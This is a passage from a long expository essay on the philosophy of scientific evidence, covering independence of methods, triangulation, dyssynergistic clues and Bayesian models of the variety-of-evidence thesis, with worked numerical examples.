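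Even if the active material was a trace of protein, the sample would still have been almost entirely DNA. It would have had the composition, ultraviolet absorption and molecular weight of DNA. A protein tightly bound to the DNA would also have moved with it in an electric field. So four of the six results were about as probable on Mirsky's hypothesis as on Avery's, which means each had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives another number close to 1. The same results were still strong evidence against rivals that did not exploit the bottleneck, such as the hypothesis that the active material was mostly protein.

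The enzyme results are harder to dismiss. Stegenga and Menon write that all six kinds of evidence relied on the same method of purification, but this is a slight simplification, because McCarty and Avery later recalled that they had begun the enzyme tests on relatively unpurified extracts. A cruder extract contains more protein, so using one does not rule out an active protein. All six analyses shared a more general assumption, that the active ingredient was not a protein too scarce or too resistant for the tests to reveal.

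The results with DNA-digesting enzymes give some reason to doubt that assumption. Avery's team compared several crude enzyme preparations and found that the ones that destroyed the transforming power were the same ones that could break down known samples of DNA. Dog serum lost both abilities when heated to 60°C, while rabbit serum kept both at 60°C and lost them at 65°C. To explain this, a defender of the protein hypothesis would have to suppose that the active protein needed intact DNA to work, or that each preparation also contained something that attacked the protein and stopped working at the same temperature as the DNA-digesting enzyme. Both are possible, but the second would be quite a coincidence.

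The conclusion turned out to be true. In 1968 Mirsky wrote that DNA had been conclusively shown 25 years earlier to be the genetic material. Stegenga attributes the change of opinion to later work, which made the 1944 results easier to interpret. That work included a 1952 experiment by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase on viruses that infect bacteria. They labeled the viruses' protein with radioactive sulfur and their DNA with radioactive phosphorus, and found that the phosphorus entered the bacteria while most of the sulfur stayed outside.

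Stegenga points out that a little protein could have entered along with the DNA, so Mirsky's objection applied to this experiment as much as to Avery's. The two experiments used different organisms and entirely different techniques, but if genes had been made of a protein that clings to DNA, both could have given the wrong answer for the same reason.

Scientists still praise the 1944 paper for its variety of evidence. Greenspan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, recommends it to students as a marvelous example of "multiple independent experimental methods", whereas Stegenga and Menon consider it a paradigm of pseudorobustness. The definition of ontic independence allows both verdicts. The methods do well by Hacking's standard, because absorbing ultraviolet light and being digested by an enzyme are unrelated processes, but badly by Salmon's, because the methods were all applied to one substance.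 The definition requires "different materials, assumptions or theories" but does not specify whether the methods have to differ in all three respects or only one. Stegenga and Menon's graph suggests that a reasonable way to decide is to ask whether the methods share any assumption that someone could seriously doubt.

### Clues that count against each other

Two methods can fail to reinforce each other even if they share no doubtful assumption. Stegenga and Menon call two results dyssynergistic if they come from ontically independent methods and each supports a hypothesis H on its own, but together they support H less than one of them does alone. In each of their worked examples, the two results together count against H.

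A detective is investigating a murder and has a list of suspects, half of whom are from La Jolla, in California. H is the hypothesis that the murderer is from La Jolla. There are two clues at the scene, a blond hair that must be the murderer's and some of the murderer's blood, which is type A. The tools for analyzing hair have no substantive assumptions in common with the tools for analyzing blood. Stegenga and Menon give percentages for the suspects' traits, which come to the following if there are 200 suspects:

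| | Blond and type A | Blond only | Type A only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From La Jolla | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| From elsewhere | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

If each suspect is equally likely to be guilty, the probability of H starts at 0.5. Of the 100 blond suspects, 60 are from La Jolla, so the hair alone raises the probability to 0.6. By the same reasoning, the blood alone would also raise it to 0.6. But of the 60 suspects with both traits, only 20 are from La Jolla, so the two clues together lower the probability to 1/3.

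Each clue has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If H had screened off the clues from each other, the pair would have had a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the probability of H would have risen to 0.69. The pair's actual ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Conditions 3 and 4 of CPI both fail. Among suspects from La Jolla, the two traits occur together less often than they would if they were independent (20 percent instead of 36), and among the others they occur together more often (40 percent instead of 16).

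The table also shows why a single clue is misleading. Every suspect with exactly one of the traits is from La Jolla. When the detective knows only about the hair, it is evidence for H because the murderer might be one of those suspects. Learning about the blood then rules out that possibility.

Even if both laboratories were perfectly reliable, the detective would be wrong to add up the clues, because the facts that the laboratories measured, C1 and C2, are connected. Stegenga and Menon suggest that such a connection might arise because the murderer belongs to a La Jolla gang that selects its members by hair color and blood type.

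In their other worked example, a doctor wants to know whether a patient will live (H). A nurse reports that the patient is receiving drug X, and a life-support machine indicates that the patient is receiving drug Y. Each drug is known to help such patients, but the two combine to form a lethal toxin. Each report on its own is therefore evidence for H, but together they are strong evidence against it.

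Stegenga and Menon give no numbers for this example. Suppose that a fifth of such patients receive X and a fifth receive Y, independently of each other, and that the reports are always correct. Suppose also that patients survive with probability 0.4 if they receive neither drug, 0.8 if they receive only one and 0.1 if they receive both.

| What the doctor knows | Probability that the patient will live |
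|---|---|
| Nothing about the drugs | 0.52 |
| The patient is receiving X | 0.66 |
| The patient is receiving Y | 0.66 |
| The patient is receiving both | 0.10 |

The arrows in this graph run from the drugs to the patient's survival, X → H ← Y, so H is a collider instead of a common cause. Before we know whether the patient survived, the two reports are probabilistically independent. Once the doctor knows that the patient survived, a report that the patient received X is strong evidence that they did not receive Y. If receiving X and receiving Y were independent among survivors, about 6.5 percent of survivors would have received both drugs, but only 0.8 percent did.

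The example works only if doctors rarely prescribe the two drugs together. With these survival rates, if more than about 36 percent of patients received each drug, a report that a patient was on either one would by itself count against H, because the danger that they were also on the other would outweigh the benefit of the first. The case would then no longer be dyssynergistic.

Stegenga and Menon admit that both examples are contrived, and they do not claim that such cases are common in science. But they also describe a third structure that seems likely to occur in practice, in which a competing hypothesis also leads to both results. The two blood tests in the previous section had this structure, because a harmless virus could set off both. The second positive weakened the case for H much less than the second clue does in La Jolla, but a second result will weaken it whenever a rival predicts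 the agreement better than H does.

### Were the clues ever ontically independent?

A defender of ontic independence could object that the drug reports were never independent, because the drugs bind to each other in the patient's body and are therefore physically related. A similar objection could apply to the murder case, where the gang connects hair color with blood type. If these objections are right, neither case is an example of ontically independent evidence failing.

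Stegenga and Menon reply that this is a different notion of ontic independence from the usual one, rather than insisting that the objector is mistaken. To tell whether two methods are independent in this sense, we would have to know the causal details of the particular case, including how the things being measured bear on the hypothesis. Looking at the instruments and the theories behind them would no longer be enough. Ontic independence would then be relative to a hypothesis, as CPI already is.

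Requiring only that the facts being measured not interact with each other, without mentioning any hypothesis, would be too strict a way for the objector to avoid this. Suppose Jones is one of the blond suspects with type A blood, and the hypothesis is now that Jones is the murderer. Jones starts as one of 200 suspects, so the probability of guilt is 0.5 percent. The hair analysis narrows the suspects to 100 and raises the probability to 1 percent, and the blood analysis narrows them to 60 and raises it to 1.7 percent.

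The hair, the blood, the laboratories and the gang are unchanged, but the two clues undermine each other as evidence that the murderer is from La Jolla and reinforce each other as evidence that the murderer is Jones. A definition of independence must therefore include the hypothesis to distinguish these two uses of the evidence.

Stegenga and Menon accept that ontic independence protects against bottlenecks, and researchers can sometimes spot a bottleneck by examining the procedures, as Avery's critics did. But ontic independence does not protect against dyssynergistic evidence.

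### How much CPI guarantees

CPI does give that protection. The multiplication of likelihood ratios in the previous section already showed this for one measure of support. Stegenga and Menon also give a more general proof, which works by contradiction. Suppose that R1 and R2 satisfy all four conditions, but that R2 does not help once we know R1:

P(H | R1 & R2) ≤ P(H | R1).

By Bayes' theorem, R2 must then be no more probable given both H and R1 than it is given R1 alone. Condition 3 allows us to drop R1 from the first of these probabilities, because R1 makes no difference to R2 once we know that H is true. So

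P(R2 | H) ≤ P(R2 | R1).

If the probability of H has not gone up, the probability of not-H has not gone down. The same reasoning, with condition 4 in place of condition 3, gives

P(R2 | not-H) ≥ P(R2 | R1).

Together these imply that R2 is no more probable if H is true than if it is false. But then R2 does not support H by itself, which contradicts condition 2. So R2 must raise the probability of H further. The same argument with the results swapped, using condition 1, shows that R1 raises the probability of H further when R2 is already given. The only exception is when one result has already made H certain.

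This proof is about the probability of H itself, so the result holds for any measure of support that gives a higher score whenever the evidence leaves H more probable. It does not depend on using the likelihood ratio.

CPI is sufficient for added support but not necessary. The clues about Jones do not satisfy it, because the two traits occur together among the other suspects more often than expected by chance (30 percent instead of 25), but the second clue still helps. Results that fail CPI may therefore still reinforce each other, though this is not guaranteed.

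The guarantee also does not ensure strong support for H. Suppose that each method comes back positive with probability 0.51 if H is true and 0.49 if it is false, and that H screens off the results from each other. This pair satisfies CPI perfectly. If the probability of H starts at 0.50, the first positive raises it to 0.51 and the second to 0.52. It would take 74 such positives in a row, all independent given H and given not-H, to raise it above 0.95.

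Philosophers have drawn much stronger conclusions than this from agreement. They have argued that scientists should be realists about unobservable entities, causes, natural kinds and whole theories, because the agreement would otherwise be a miracle. Stegenga and Menon call this extra force "special epistemic oomph" and deny that CPI provides it. Showing that agreement makes something more likely to exist falls far short of justifying the belief that it exists. They agree with Schupbach here, although they defend probabilistic definitions against some of his other criticisms. They also doubt that experimenters can often know that CPI holds.

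Salmon's argument about atoms succeeds only if the agreement among Perrin's measurements would have been extremely improbable had atoms not existed. Conditions 3 and 4 determine how to combine the probabilities of the separate results, but they don't limit how large those probabilities can be. A defender of the argument has to study the measurements themselves to show that the probabilities are small.

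## Kuorikoski and Marchionni: independence as separate sources of error

CPI specifies how the probabilities of two results must be related, but not what could make them related that way. Kuorikoski and Marchionni look for the answer in the physical processes that produce the results. On their account, two methods are independent if those processes do not share systematic errors or biases.

### From data to phenomena

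The account relies on a distinction that James Bogen and James Woodward drew between data, phenomena and theories. Data are the records that a particular procedure produces, such as instrument readings or answers to a questionnaire. A phenomenon is a stable and at least partly repeatable effect, which researchers usually infer from data because they cannot observe it directly. Theories explain phenomena. For example, thermometer readings from many samples of lead are data, the melting point of lead is a phenomenon, and a theory of how metal atoms bond might explain why lead melts at that temperature.

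Someone who infers the melting point from the readings has to consider what caused them, since they might reflect impurities or a faulty thermometer rather than the melting of the lead. An inference from the melting point to the theory can go wrong because the theory doesn't imply that lead melts at that temperature, or because another theory implies it too. The theory does not cause the melting point, so no causal process between the two could go wrong.

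This is why Kuorikoski and Marchionni confine triangulation to inferences from data to phenomena. They define it as using several methods to detect or measure the same thing, to check that the result isn't an artifact of one method. A theory may also gain support by explaining several different phenomena, as Newton's theory of gravity did with the tides and the orbits of the planets. This isn't triangulation, because the tides are not a second measurement of the orbits, and it makes little sense to suppose that the two share a measurement error.

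The restriction also makes independence easier to investigate. Researchers need to know what errors each method is prone to, not every assumption behind it. They can often find these errors by experiment, for instance by calibrating the method on something they already understand.

### Why unrelated errors lead to screening off

Suppose that two methods measure a quantity whose true value is X. Each measurement is the true value plus an error, and the error has two parts:

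D1 = X + b1 + u1

D2 = X + b2 + u2.

Here b is the method's bias, which is the same every time someone uses it, and u is a random disturbance, which is different every time. The true value, X, is a common cause of both measurements. Subtracting X from D1 leaves only the first method's error, so for someone who already knows X, D1 helps predict D2 only if the two errors are statistically dependent. If the errors are independent whatever the value of X, X screens off the measurements from each other.

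Kuorikoski and Marchionni give one reason to expect independent random errors and another to expect independent biases. If the two processes do not affect each other, a random disturbance in one should not disturb the other. If the processes are of different kinds, a bias in one should not make a bias in the other more likely. Two processes can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Two thermometers of the same model in different buildings have unconnected disturbances but may share a design fault. A thermometer and a camera in the same room probably have no design fault in common, but a power surge could disturb both.

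Biases matter more in the long run, because repetition does not remove them. Suppose a surveyor measures the height of a hill by a method with a typical bias of 3 meters, in an unknown direction, and a typical random error of 4 meters. (These are standard deviations, so a single measurement has a typical error of √(3² + 4²) = 5 meters.) The surveyor can average repeated measurements by this method, or average measurements by different methods that have the same typical errors but unrelated biases.

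| Number of measurements | Typical error of the average, same method | Typical error of the average, different methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 4 | 3.6 m | 2.5 m |
| 16 | 3.2 m | 1.3 m |
| 100 | 3.0 m | 0.5 m |

Repeating the same method never brings the surveyor's typical error below 3 meters, and even a hundred repetitions are less accurate than four different methods.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni say that reliability independence brings about confirmational independence. This would be false if reliability independence meant only satisfying Wimsatt's formula for joint failure, because pair D, in the earlier comparison of definitions, satisfies the formula even though its methods' errors are connected. The connection when H is true cancels out the opposite connection when H is false. Kuorikoski and Marchionni's condition is about the causes of error, so it excludes pair D. It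 can also allow pair E, whose methods fail together more often than the formula predicts only because each separately errs more often when H is false. The causal condition is therefore a better guide to screening off than the formula.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni treat complete independence as an ideal. Real methods usually share some errors, and the more reason there is to suspect a shared error that matters, the less the methods' agreement should count.

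### Independent about one claim but not another

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the brain's blood, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce when they communicate. Because these are different physical processes, Kuorikoski and Marchionni regard the two methods as fairly independent ways of finding which brain area is active.

The two methods are much less independent as ways of finding out what the brain is doing, because both rely on the same assumptions about which functions belong to which areas. To conclude from a scan that a person is afraid, for instance, researchers must also assume that activity in a certain area indicates fear.

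In a causal graph, the mental state is one step further back:

fear → activity in the area → fMRI result and MEG result

Once we know whether the area is active, the result of one scan gives us no further information about the result of the other. If we know only whether the person is afraid, the results can still be correlated, because both depend on the area's activity.

Suppose the area is active in 80 percent of frightened people and 30 percent of calm ones. Each scanner reports activity with probability 0.9 when the area is active and 0.1 when it is not. The likelihood ratios for the two claims then differ greatly.

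| Claim | One positive scan | Two positive scans | Any number of positive scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The area is active | 9 | 81 | no limit |
| The person is afraid | 2.2 | 2.6 | at most 2.7 |

Even a perfect scanner could not raise the likelihood ratio for fear above about 2.7, because that is the ratio (0.8/0.3) when researchers know for certain that the area is active. To learn more about whether the person is afraid, they would need evidence that does not depend on this area, such as the person's heart rate or what the person says.

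### Do people really care about fairness?

People give to charity, share when they don't have to, and pay to punish those who treat others unfairly. Some economists say people do this because they have *social preferences*, meaning they care about how others fare or about fairness itself. Kuorikoski and Marchionni illustrate their account with the debate over these preferences. The debate resembles the one about the goals of trained agents, since both involve inferring a motive from behavior.

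Much of the evidence comes from two laboratory games. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player, called the responder, can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, and a purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero. But Gospic, Mohlin and colleagues (2011), in *Limbic Justice*, report that responders reject offers of 20 percent or less about half the time.

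The behavior is well documented, but its motive is disputed. Players might be following habits from everyday life, where people usually meet again, without realizing that the game is played only once. They might want others to think well of them. Or they might be trying to play an unfamiliar game correctly. If any of these explanations is right, the apparent concern for others is an artifact of the experiment. The same person also behaves less consistently from one game to another than we would expect if the motive were stable.

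Some researchers hoped brain scans would settle the matter. In a review of such studies, Ernst Fehr and Ian Krajbich argued that social rewards activate much the same circuits as other rewards, which suggests that social preferences are genuine preferences. However, the philosopher Don Ross complained that many of these experiments simply repeated well-known games with the players in a scanner.

This complaint is serious on Kuorikoski and Marchionni's account. Suppose some feature of the experiment other than the unfair offer makes a player angry. The anger causes the player to reject the offer and also shows up on the scan. The two kinds of data then agree for a reason unrelated to fairness. The scan may be good evidence that the player had an emotional reaction, but it does not show what the player was reacting to.

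Critics also objected that the firing of neurons and an economist's concept of utility are too different to compare. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that researchers can triangulate without translating one into the other, as long as both kinds of data vary with the phenomenon and the researchers have a plausible account of how the phenomenon causes each.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni suggest making the evidence more independent by changing the game, altering players' emotions directly with a drug, or asking players why they acted as they did.

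In one of the drug experiments, Gospic and colleagues randomly gave 35 people either a placebo or oxazepam, a benzodiazepine that reduces anxiety, and scanned their brains while they responded to offers in the ultimatum game. The placebo group rejected 37.6 percent of unfair offers and the oxazepam group 19.0 percent. The drug also made the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, respond less to unfair offers, but both groups rated the offers as about equally unfair.

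Because the researchers assigned the drug at random, the result is better evidence about causes than a scan alone. It suggests that emotion drives some of the rejections, which counts against the idea that players were only following a mistaken strategy that was selfish and unemotional. But a drug that dulls anger should reduce rejections whether the anger comes from the unfair offer or from being stuck in a noisy scanner. Neither group ever rejected a fair offer, although players heard fair and unfair offers under the same conditions, which counts against the scanner as the source of the anger. This is not decisive, since a player irritated by the scanner might reject only small offers, which cost less to reject.

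The result itself is also shaky. The difference in rejection rates was barely significant, and it fell just short of significance when the researchers controlled for sex. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game* did not replicate the link between amygdala activity and rejection. Fernandes, Garcez and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Concomitant Benzodiazepines and Antidepressants Long-Term Use on Social Decision-Making*, found that 13 people who took both kinds of drug accepted fewer offers than 13 who took neither. This does not directly contradict the oxazepam result, because the users were also taking antidepressants, had taken both drugs for at least a year, and were more anxious and depressed than the comparison group.

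Kuorikoski and Marchionni also cite an experiment with oxytocin, a hormone that many researchers have linked to trust. The evidence for that link has since weakened. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, recount how a famous 2005 finding that an oxytocin nasal spray increases trust failed to replicate in six studies and then in a large preregistered one. The effect may still hold for men who are not very trusting. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, gave 359 such men oxytocin or a placebo and found that oxytocin increased their trusting behavior by roughly 15 percent. Even when methods have entirely separate sources of error, their agreement doesn't mean much unless each method is also reliable to some degree.

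Self-reports have different weaknesses. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think it unlikely, though possible, that players would say they were angry about unfair treatment if they had really acted out of frustration with the laboratory. Self-reports are less useful for testing the hypothesis that players want others to think well of them. A player who makes a generous offer to impress the experimenter has the same reason to claim a generous motive afterwards, so the offer and the self-report share a bias.

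Even if all these methods gave the same result, they would establish only that social preferences exist in the laboratory. Everyday life may contain few situations like a one-off game with a stranger, and social preferences may not produce generous behavior where a general theory predicts it. To decide between such a theory and its rivals, economists have to make the other kind of inference, from phenomena to theories.

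### Different methods can give the same evidence

In *Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science*, Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2023) generalize the lesson of the brain scans to the principle that variety of evidence is what matters, not variety of methods or data. They argue against the assumption that combining qualitative and quantitative methods by itself makes a study more convincing.

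Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out that data are always *of* something, and the process that produced them determines what kind of data they are. Evidence is a fact about the data that gives us a reason to believe a particular claim, so it is always *for* something. A rejected offer and a brain scan are therefore different kinds of data, but they may add little variety as evidence about the player's motive if both depend on the same assumption about what made the player angry.

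Conversely, one method can provide different kinds of evidence, as when researchers use one randomized trial to find out whether a policy works and another to find out how it works. So counting the methods can exaggerate or understate how varied the evidence is.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni distinguish three ways in which varied evidence can help, and illustrate them with a criminal trial:

- **Triangulation.** Two eyewitnesses who do not know each other, and who were standing in different places, both say they saw the suspect at the scene.
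- **Security.** One eyewitness saw the suspect, and an expert testifies that the eyewitness was close enough to see clearly.
- **Integration.** A ballistics expert explains how someone fired the gun, and a psychologist discusses the suspect's motives.

Triangulation requires independent evidence for a single claim. Security requires the expert's evidence to be free of the errors that might affect the eyewitness, but the expert says nothing about who committed the crime. Integration does not require independence, because the two experts address different parts of the case.

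The fairness ratings in the oxazepam experiment are an example of security. They make it less likely that the drug reduced rejections by changing what the players considered unfair, so the drop is easier to interpret. They do not show that people reject offers because they care about fairness.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni also argue that the methods must support claims that can bear on one another. If a qualitative study and a quantitative study used incommensurable concepts of causation, which share no terms for comparison, one could conclude that a labor-market policy reduces employment and the other that it increases employment without any real disagreement. Combining the studies would then achieve nothing. *Triangulation, incommensurability, and conditionalization* (2024), however, uses a nonstandard Bayesian model to argue that in a related case, where the methods rely on incommensurable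 theories, agreement can still be valuable.

### Could one method triangulate with itself?

Hudson thinks that varied methods are useful only for something like integration. If we learn from one procedure that an object tastes sweet, from another that it is white inside and from a third that it is crunchy, we can conclude that it is probably an apple. He sees no special value in establishing the *same* property by several procedures.

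Hudson argues in *Seeing Things* (2013) that if the truth of a claim screens off one witness's report from another's, it should also screen off a report from itself. One witness would then be as good as two. Stegenga, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replied that this is a mistake about probability. If a claim is true, a witness might report it with probability 0.8. But given that the claim is true *and* that the witness has reported it, the probability of that report is 1. The report is therefore not independent of itself, for the same reason that the copying assistant's result was not independent of the original.

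Kuorikoski and Marchionni consider a stronger version of the objection, in which someone uses the same method twice and gets two separate results. They accept that a method could triangulate with itself if its successive results were independent, and they describe two ways this might happen. One is that the method has no bias, in which case repeating it is the right thing to do. Someone who wants to know the average height in a population, for example, should take more random samples rather than look for a different method. If the surveyor's method had no bias, the average of 100 measurements would have a typical error of 0.4 meters, slightly smaller than 100 different methods could achieve.

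The other possibility is that each use of the method involves a different causal process with different biases, but then it is hard to see why we should call it the same method. Ordinarily, a method's bias persists from one use to the next, so successive results are not independent and the objection fails.

The same is true of the trivially modified repetitions in Hudson's 2026 paper. Even if we know that the hill is 500 meters high, a first measurement of 503 meters suggests that the surveyor's method may have an upward bias, which makes the next measurement more likely to be too high as well.

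Hudson also argues that defenders of convergence make variety unnecessary when they assume that each procedure is right more often than chance, because repeating one procedure would then be enough. Hudson overlooks the difference between a procedure that is right 62 percent of the time on every question and one that is usually right on most questions but usually wrong on the rest.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a theorem about this difference in voting. Suppose a group votes on a series of yes-or-no questions. On easy questions, each voter is right with probability 0.8. On hard questions, where the available evidence is misleading, each is right with probability 0.2. If 70 percent of the questions are easy, each voter is right 62 percent of the time overall. The table compares this group with one whose members are right with probability 0.62 on every question, independently of one another.

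| Number of voters | Chance that the majority is right, no hard questions | Chance that the majority is right, 30 percent hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The voters in the two groups are equally reliable as individuals. But in the group that faces hard questions, the chance that the majority is right can never exceed 70 percent, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on those questions. Repeating a biased procedure has the same problem. To do better, researchers need a method that tends to err on different questions.

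Finally, *Seeing Things* argues that scientists should use their most reliable method and ignore the rest. This would waste evidence. If the best method is right 95 percent of the time and an independent one is right 70 percent of the time, a positive result from the first raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.95, and a positive result from the second raises it to 0.98. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example in which doctors could endanger patients by ignoring the weaker method. One small randomized trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2 percent, while ten large studies of a less respected kind find that it increases the risk by 1 percent.

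### Which causal networks make results independent

Dietrich and Spiekermann also work out which causal networks guarantee which kinds of independence. They write about people's opinions, but the results apply equally to methods. The table gives their conditions, assuming that no opinion influences another. In it, "the truth" means the fact the opinions are about.

| Kind of independence | When the network guarantees it |
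|---|---|
| Unconditional | The opinions have no common causes |
| Given the truth | The truth is the only common cause of the opinions |
| Given all common causes | Always |
| Given the truth and all common causes | The truth is not a joint effect of different opinions or of their separate causes |

In one of their examples, jurors are more inclined to acquit when the weather is sunny. Their votes are then correlated even when we know whether the defendant is guilty, just as the two blood tests were correlated because of the harmless virus. The votes are independent only given both the weather and the truth about the defendant's guilt.

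In Kuorikoski and Marchionni's ideal case, the phenomenon is the only common cause of the data, which corresponds to independence given the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this condition rarely holds in the real world. Taken literally, it never does, since any two experiments depend on the scientists having oxygen to breathe. Kuorikoski and Marchionni use this example themselves, and reply that we need to worry only about common causes that could plausibly produce data resembling the effects of the phenomenon. That is reasonable, but it makes the judgment of independence depend on which common causes the researchers have thought of.

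The last row of the table describes cases in which two methods have separate errors and still fail to be independent given the truth. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, an intelligence agency knows that two suspects will hold a secret meeting if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches the first suspect, another watches the second, and the agents cannot communicate. Suppose we know that no meeting took place. If the first agent expected a meeting, the first suspect probably left home, so the second suspect probably stayed in, and the second agent probably expected no meeting.

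Stegenga and Menon's example of a patient on two drugs has the same structure. The nurse's report and the machine's can both be accurate and share no source of error. But the drugs affect whether the patient survives, whereas Kuorikoski and Marchionni's model requires the phenomenon to cause the data. So their account does not apply to the patient's survival, although it would apply to two separate tests for the same drug in the patient's blood. It can also apply to motives, since a motive may cause the behavior from which researchers infer it.

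## Whether more independence always means more support

If shared errors make agreement less convincing, we might expect that removing some of them always makes it more convincing. The *variety-of-evidence thesis* is the general claim that, other things equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that more independence does not always mean more support. They used Bayesian networks, causal graphs with probabilities attached to the variables. Later writers objected to one of their assumptions and built models with different ones, but the result holds in those models too.

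In these models, "other things equal" means that H always has the same prior probability and that each positive result alone supports H equally. Any difference in support must then come from how the results are related.

### Different machines and different markers

A doctor wants to know whether a patient has a certain disease (H). People with the disease are more likely than others to have a particular marker in their blood, and a laboratory machine tests for the marker.

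H → marker → result ← condition of the machine

A positive result can mislead the doctor if the machine is faulty or if the patient has the marker but not the disease. A second test could therefore add variety by using a different machine, a different marker, or both.

Claveau and Grenier study both kinds of variety in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Two machines have separate reliability if learning that one is faulty does not change the probability that the other is, a condition close to reliability independence. Two markers are separate testable consequences of a hypothesis H if H screens them off from each other.

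### What does an unreliable source do?

Bovens and Hartmann assume that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive result with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. In one of their numerical examples, translated into blood tests, a machine has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable machine gives a positive result 20 percent of the time. The marker is present in 90 percent of people with the disease and 10 percent of people without it. The prior probability of the disease is 0.5. Two positive tests for the marker raise that probability to 0.77 if they come from two machines, but to 0.80 if they come from one.

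One machine does better here because a randomizer would give two positives only 4 percent of the time. The second positive is therefore good evidence that the machine works, and raises the probability of that from 0.38 to 0.76. With two machines, the second result is direct evidence about only the second machine. Bovens and Hartmann prove that, for a single marker, one machine beats two whenever

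(1 − r) × (1 − a) > 1/2,

where r is the probability that a machine is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive result. This can happen only if the machine is more likely to be unreliable than reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science rarely give random answers. If an economist computes a misleading correlation twice from the same data, the answer will be the same both times. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to show neutrinos traveling faster than light. The same result from an exact rerun would have reassured physicists if they had suspected the equipment of producing random results, but they suspected a constant fault, which would have affected the rerun too. A second experiment, ICARUS, was more useful because it shared OPERA's neutrino beam but had its own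 detector. The eventual official explanation was a defect in OPERA's detector.

Claveau therefore models an unreliable source as having a fixed bias, so that it always gives a positive result or always gives a negative one. We don't know in advance which way it is biased. Applied to the same numbers, the two models give different verdicts:

| Two positive tests for one marker | Likelihood ratio if faulty machines randomize | Likelihood ratio if faulty machines have a fixed bias |
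|---|---|---|
| From one machine | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| From two machines | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The models give the same result for two machines because the laboratory uses each machine only once, so it doesn't matter whether a machine would repeat its errors. If the bias is fixed, a second test for the same marker on the same machine is certain to match the first, so the ratio stays at 1.9, the value for a single positive. In that case, two fully separate sources are always better than one source used twice.

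But real sources are often only partly independent, as OPERA and ICARUS were. When Claveau allows for degrees of independence, the thesis fails again, though only if the sources are at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. Suppose the sources test H directly, have a 5 percent chance of being reliable, and have a 90 percent chance of a positive bias if they are unreliable. One positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.058. If a second positive result comes from a source that is one tenth of the way to full independence on Claveau's scale, the ratio falls to 1.052. With full independence, it rises to 1.12. None of these ratios gives H much support, and Claveau suggests that the failure could be read as a warning against extremely weak sources rather than as a refutation of the thesis.

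### Sources that are only somewhat biased

Both models treat an unreliable source as entirely uninformative. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, find this unrealistic. They also object that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long run of identical results from one instrument never looks too good to be true. In Osimani and Landes's model, a reliable source makes occasional random errors. A biased source gives positive results more often than a reliable one, whether H is true or false, but it doesn't give them every time. A drug company's studies of its own products might be biased in this way.

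Using two sources is now better than using one source twice if positive results from a biased source have a lower likelihood ratio than those from a reliable source, and worse if they have a higher one. The probability that a source is biased does not affect which is better, as long as it is neither 0 nor 1.

In the following cases, a source has an even chance of being reliable or biased. A reliable source gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, so a positive result from it has a likelihood ratio of 4.

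| Biased source: chance of a positive if H is true, false | Its likelihood ratio | Two positives from one source | Two positives from two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.90, 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.99, 0.22 | 4.5 | 18.3 | 18.2 |

In the last row, the "biased" source almost always gives a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and it gives only slightly more false positives than the reliable source, so a positive result from it is better evidence. Two positives from one source make it more likely that the source is of this better kind. It is odd to call such a source biased, and the advantage of using one source twice is tiny. Osimani and Landes conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased sources are very biased.

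*Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* points out that the thesis fails here for nearly the opposite reason than in Bovens and Hartmann's model. In their model, agreement supports H by suggesting that the source is reliable, whereas here it does so by suggesting that the source is biased.

In both models, repeated results from one source reveal more about that source than the same number of results from different sources reveal about each of them. Landes and Osimani (2020) derive a surprising consequence in *On the Assessed Strength of Agents' Bias*: after the same number of reports, it can be more likely that two sources are both biased than that a single source is. Suppose that a drug company's chief scientist is 90 percent likely to be biased, and that biased scientists are a tenth as likely as reliable ones to report that their company's drug doesn't work. If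 one scientist reports two such failures, the probability that this scientist is biased falls to 8 percent. If two scientists at unconnected companies report one failure each, the probability that both are biased falls from 81 percent to only 22 percent.

### Four ways to test twice

Claveau and Grenier return to fixed biases and add the second kind of variety, separate consequences. Let p be the probability that a marker is present in a patient with the disease, and q the probability that it is present in a patient without it. A machine works perfectly with probability r. If faulty, it is stuck on positive with probability α and on negative otherwise, so its overall probability of being stuck on positive is s = α(1 − r).

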